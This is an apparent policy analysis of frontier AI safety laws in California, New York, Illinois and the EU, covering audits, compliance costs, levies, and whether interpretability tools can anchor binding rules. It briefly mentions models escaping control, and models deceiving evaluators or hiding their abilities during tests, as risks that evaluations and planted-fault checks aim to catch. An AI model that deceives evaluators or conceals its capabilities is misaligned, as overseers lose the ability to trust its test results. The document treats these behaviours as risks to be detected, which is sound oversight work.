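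Some industries have sought outside safety oversight, while others have come under it only after a disaster. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify consumer products because some buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. In the 1920s, American aviation leaders pushed for federal safety rules because they believed the business could not reach its full potential without them. But American drug companies did not need approval to sell a medicine until after a toxic product killed more than 100 people in 1937. A toaster buyer can see the mark and choose among many brands, whereas a business that needs the most capable AI model has few alternatives.

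The late 2026 agreements show that developers will accept some auditing without a legal duty. The immediate reasons were public pledges and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. This kind of pressure can fade, and it lets the developer choose the scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not affect decisions.

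Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary auditing also puts careful developers at a disadvantage if their rivals avoid the cost. They expect private demand to grow, but both measures they recommend for speeding up adoption are for governments to take. One is to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude and require frontier companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover. The other is to make audits a condition of public contracts.

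## What regulators can require, and at what cost

A voluntary audit covers only what the developer agrees to, but lawmakers can set the scope themselves. Their rules become expensive mainly when developers have to repeat the work. Lawmakers can apply a duty once to each developer, or to every model, version or use. Whether anyone gains from building a tool that many models can share depends on which they choose.

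### Why the unit of a duty matters

Suppose a law requires developers to inspect their models' internals. As in the earlier example of slow and fast releases, a separate tool costs $200,000 each time, while a shared tool costs $600,000 to build and $20,000 to attach. A developer releases five versions of each of its four models in a year.

| Inspections required | Number | Separate tools | Shared tool |
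|---|---|---|---|
| One per developer | 1 | $200,000 | $620,000 |
| One per model | 4 | $800,000 | $680,000 |
| One per version | 20 | $4,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under a per-developer duty, this developer has no reason to build the shared tool. Under a per-version duty, the tool saves $3 million, but the developer still pays five times the cost of a single inspection.

None of the laws below requires a check on every use. If one did, the cost of each reading would matter most, so a probe would be far more practical than an explainer.

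### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by its developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. At the computing prices used so far, 10²⁶ operations cost about $560 million. Large developers probably pay less, but few small companies could afford to train such a model.

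The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. For each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose nearly the same duties.

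| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Already in force | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
| Once per large developer | Framework | Framework, disclosure statement, share of the regulator's costs | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| For each new or substantially modified model | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report |
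| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Developers have some control over how often the per-model duty applies, because each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed bill, which preceded the version the governor signed in July 2026, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for this, but the developer may insist on review at its own offices and forbid copying. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

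The audit covers the company's procedures, so the auditor needs a model's activations only if the developer's framework includes a commitment that involves them. A developer that commits to checking every new model's activations for signs of deception creates a legal duty for itself, since breaking its framework can cost it up to $1 million. Developers can avoid that risk by not making the commitment, so the law gives them a reason to keep interpretability out of their frameworks.

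Other states also considered requiring audits. A draft of California's SB 53, analysed by the State Assembly, would have required them from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. New York also dropped the audit requirement from its RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

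Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. On cost, the laws are closer to a national standard, because their thresholds and most of their wording are the same, so a developer can use one framework and one set of reports in all three states. The main additional cost is the Illinois audit.

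### The European Union

The EU's AI Act attaches its main duties to models, and its thresholds are lower. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Providers of such models mainly have to document them. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These extra duties apply even if the model is open source.

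Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above the threshold of 10²³ operations, with another 126 possible, The Stack reported. The drafters of the EU's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. They also warned that the 10²⁵ threshold for those duties could soon become outdated.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code or by another adequate method. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model with systemic risk, and another before releasing a change that undermines the case for its safety. For their most capable models, they must normally update their report to the Commission at least every six months. They must also bring in independent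 evaluators, unless they search for qualified ones and find none.

Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that matched Google's autumn pace of four models in seven weeks would have about 35 business days for all four, so it would have to run several evaluations at once or reuse earlier results.

The code allows some reuse. A signatory need not repeat parts of an assessment that still apply, and it can write one report for several models if their assessments depend on each other. It can also skip the independent evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For this, the new model must:

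- create no materially different risk scenario;
- score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not add to the risk;
- have no known differences from the old model that could materially increase the risk.

An interpretability tool that works on both versions could provide evidence for the last condition. But the word "known" discourages developers from checking, because a developer that compares the two models' activations and finds a worrying difference loses the exemption, which it may keep if it never looks. A regulator could fix this by requiring the comparison before granting the exemption, though developers would then have to repeat it for each version.

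### The Commission's own evaluations

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. Under *Article 92*, it can also examine a model itself when the provider's information is not enough to determine compliance, or to investigate systemic risks.

The detailed rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's parameters and permission to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. That appears to cover reading and changing activations, which most interpretability tools require. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's employees have, and can order the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators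 are doing.

These powers go much further than the voluntary agreements of late 2026, but the Commission still needs people who can use them. It can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contract they had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have recent agreements with developers. A strict reading would rule out many of the few people in this profession, although such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert.

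### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the new provider normally has to document only the modification. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

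By the earlier estimate, training Gemma 2 9B took 4.3 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which would cost roughly $800,000. Fine-tuning all nine billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/26,000 of the threshold. Almost none of the models that people upload to Hugging Face would come close to it.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the provider does to its own model after the main training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue through every update.

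The California and New York laws apply to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to train a frontier model. Someone who lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore appears to fall outside them.

These rules spare small publishers a cost they could not pay, but compute is a poor measure of danger because removing a model's safeguards takes very little of it. No one is required to check most variants, so a regulator that wants them checked would have to pay for the scans or require repositories or the businesses that deploy the models to do the checking.

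### Whether the laws require interpretability

None of these laws requires a developer to use interpretability, and the three state laws do not mention it. The code by Samwald and colleagues comes closest. It requires evaluation teams to have adequate access to a model, including its activations "as appropriate". It also lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk, and calls for evaluators to minimise the chance that a model deceives them or hides its abilities during tests.

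Their examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies and models with planted faults, but no tool that reads activations. A signatory can therefore probably comply by using only behavioural tests. But signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations, so they might have to use tools that read activations if those become part of the state of the art, even without new legislation.

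New York has another route through its financial services department. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as having broad rulemaking authority. The department can consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and could use this power to ask developers which internal tools they used on a model and what they found. Ordering developers to use a particular tool would be harder to justify as a reporting requirement.

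### What compliance might cost

The laws contain no estimate of compliance costs, so any rough figure has to be based on the work they call for. The European code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If three people spend 20 business days on each risk, the work takes 1,920 hours and costs $192,000 at $100 an hour. Running the earlier set of agent benchmarks eight times adds about $46,000, for a total of about $238,000 per model.

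The closest figure for a per-developer duty like the Illinois audit is the $384,000 estimated earlier for six people over four months. An audit of procedures alone might take less time.

The table compares a developer with just over $500 million in revenue and ten new models a year with a small developer with $20 million and one model. For each model, a developer must complete the $238,000 evaluation and an internal inspection. The inspection costs $200,000 with a separate tool, or $20,000 with a shared tool that someone else has built.

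| Yearly duty | Large developer | Share of revenue | Small developer | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit per developer | $384,000 | 0.08% | $384,000 | 1.9% |
| Per model, separate tools | $4,380,000 | 0.9% | $438,000 | 2.2% |
| Per model, shared tool | $2,580,000 | 0.5% | $258,000 | 1.3% |

The per-developer duty takes 25 times as large a share of the small developer's revenue as of the large developer's, because the large developer earns 25 times as much. Under the per-model duty, the small developer's share is only 2.5 times as large, because the large developer has ten times as many models to check. The per-model duty costs the small developer less than the single per-developer audit only with the shared tool.

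Lawmakers have spared small developers most of this. The Illinois audit applies only above $500 million in revenue, and small firms that follow the European code can submit less detailed reports and ask the EU's AI Office for support. But a revenue threshold makes costs jump suddenly, since a developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million has to pay for the whole audit.

Penalties limit how expensive a duty can be before developers prefer to break it. If skipping a $384,000 audit risks a $1 million fine, skipping is cheaper whenever the chance of a fine is below 38%. For a repeat violation, with a $3 million fine, the threshold falls to 13%. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. At $10 million, the threshold would be 4%. Damage to the developer's reputation would also discourage violations,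 but a $1 million fine is less than half the $2.6 million to $4.4 million that the per-model duty would cost the large developer.

### What a tool needs before a rule can rest on it

A developer can dispute a bad result in court, so a regulator needs more from a tool than a researcher does. Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. An interpretability tool therefore needs known error rates and repeatable results. It also needs access to activations, and the standard for judging it must still apply when developers change their architectures.

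Probes can meet an error-rate requirement for properties with plenty of labelled examples, such as harmful intent. Nobody has a comparable error rate for unknown faults. The rate at which a tool finds planted behaviours depends heavily on how researchers planted them, so a regulator would not know which rate applies to a real model.

False alarms matter as much as missed faults if an alarm blocks a release. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 5% of sound versions. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* releases is

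*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

If a test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and its errors are independent, a developer that releases two safe models a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and one that releases 26 has a 74% chance. A rule that stopped every flagged release would therefore mostly penalize developers for releasing often. A better rule would require further investigation of each alarm by a deadline, and count the expert hours as part of the cost.

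A published probe or SAE gives nearly the same reading each time on the same activations, but training a new SAE can produce different features. A rule that requires repeatable results would therefore have to name an exact version. Explainers are less stable because their answers can change with the wording of the question, so two auditors could follow the same procedure and reach different conclusions.

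**Access.** The Commission can demand the access these tools need. An Illinois auditor can demand it only when needed to check compliance with the framework and reporting rules, and the European code makes it depend on what is "appropriate". This is the easiest of the four gaps for lawmakers to close because closing it does not depend on research progress.

A rule that tests whether a developer's tool can find faults in a model would outlast one written around layers or features, which could stop making sense for a new architecture. An independent body would plant faults in copies of the model, and the tool would have to find a set share of them without too many false alarms. The same test works for a probe, an explainer or a method that nobody has invented yet, but someone has to repeat it for each base model. A rule could instead require a dictionary to explain at least 90% of the variance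 in a model's activations, but the tests on pruned models showed that a dictionary can meet such a requirement even when the model is broken.

| | Probe | Feature dictionary | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known error rate | For properties with labelled examples | Not for unknown faults | Depends heavily on how researchers planted the fault |
| Repeatable | Yes | Yes, for a fixed version | Partly |
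| After a change of architecture | Cheap to refit | Needs a new dictionary or connector | May need retraining |

On this evidence, only probes for specific, named properties are close to usable in a binding rule. For the other tools, a regulator can reasonably require developers to give auditors access, disclose which tools they used, and publish how well those tools detected planted faults. The regulator cannot yet treat a result that shows no faults as proof that a model is safe.

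### Who pays the fixed cost

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to pay for its own tools. A developer knows its own models best, can keep its methods secret and can start without waiting for anyone else. But the industry pays for the same work several times, smaller developers bear a heavier burden, and the regulator has to rely on tools built by the companies it supervises.

A consortium would let developers split the cost. Samwald and colleagues encourage signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and a legal duty on all of them would reduce the temptation to free-ride. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A joint testing tool is easier to defend than a joint decision about when to release models. The antitrust risk grows if members agree to hold back every model that fails the test or deny the tool to a new rival. A consortium could reduce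 that risk by admitting any developer on the same terms, leaving each to decide on its own releases, and having the regulator set the pass mark.

A levy requires every developer it covers to pay. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering their laws. Because the money is for administration, using it to build interpretability tools would probably require new legislation. Neither law defines how to calculate the shares, and the method makes a large difference. Suppose a tool costs $30 million and three developers have revenues of $50 billion, $9.5 billion and $500 million, and release 26, 10 and 4 models a year. The smallest developer would pay $250,000 if shares were based on revenue and $3 million if they were based on the number of models released.

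| How the levy is divided | Largest developer | Middle developer | Smallest developer | Smallest developer's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | 2% |
| By number of models | $19.5 million | $7.5 million | $3 million | 0.6% |
| By revenue | $25 million | $4.75 million | $250,000 | 0.05% |

Splitting the cost in proportion to revenue would burden the smallest developer least. Splitting it by the number of models each developer releases would come closest to charging developers for the work they cause, but would also give them a reason to call a new model an update.

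A public institute, funded by a levy or taxes, could also own the tools. It could use them on every developer's models, which would make *N* as large as possible, and it would have no product to protect. It could keep some planted faults secret so developers could not tune their tools to the test. A government could easily afford the computing for a suite like the first Gemma Scope. California is planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that could host such work if lawmakers fund it.

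Staff would be harder to find, because an institute would compete with developers for the same few experts. It would also need secure access to closed models and need to keep up with new releases. If a tool took six months to procure, the developer might already have replaced the model it was meant for.

Splitting the costs between a public institute and developers avoids some of these problems. The institute would build the planted-fault tests and maintain tools for popular open-weight models, since no single company has enough reason to do either. Developers would pay to fit and validate tools for their own closed models, because those costs depend on how many models they release and how much each one changes.

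### The case against choosing a method now

A legal requirement to use a particular tool would create steady demand for it. Suppliers could count on the tool being used on enough models to recover their fixed costs, and auditors would train people to use it. The same demand would also make the tool hard to replace, because developers would spend money on passing the required test and suppliers would lobby to keep it.

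Interpretability methods have changed too quickly for a law to safely require a specific one. A law written in 2024 would probably have required sparse autoencoders, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its research towards other methods a year later. A law written in 2026 might have required natural language autoencoders, whose accuracy other researchers soon questioned.

If regulators wait to set requirements, developers can choose the tools that make their models look best, and nobody has to measure how often those tools fail. The European code partly solves this by calling for state-of-the-art methods, while accepting alternatives that achieve the same or better results more efficiently. But this standard changes as research advances, so developers cannot know in advance what it will require, and each new method could make every model more expensive. A regulator could limit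 this uncertainty by publishing a yearly list of accepted methods with their measured error rates, and letting developers use anything that does at least as well on the same planted faults.
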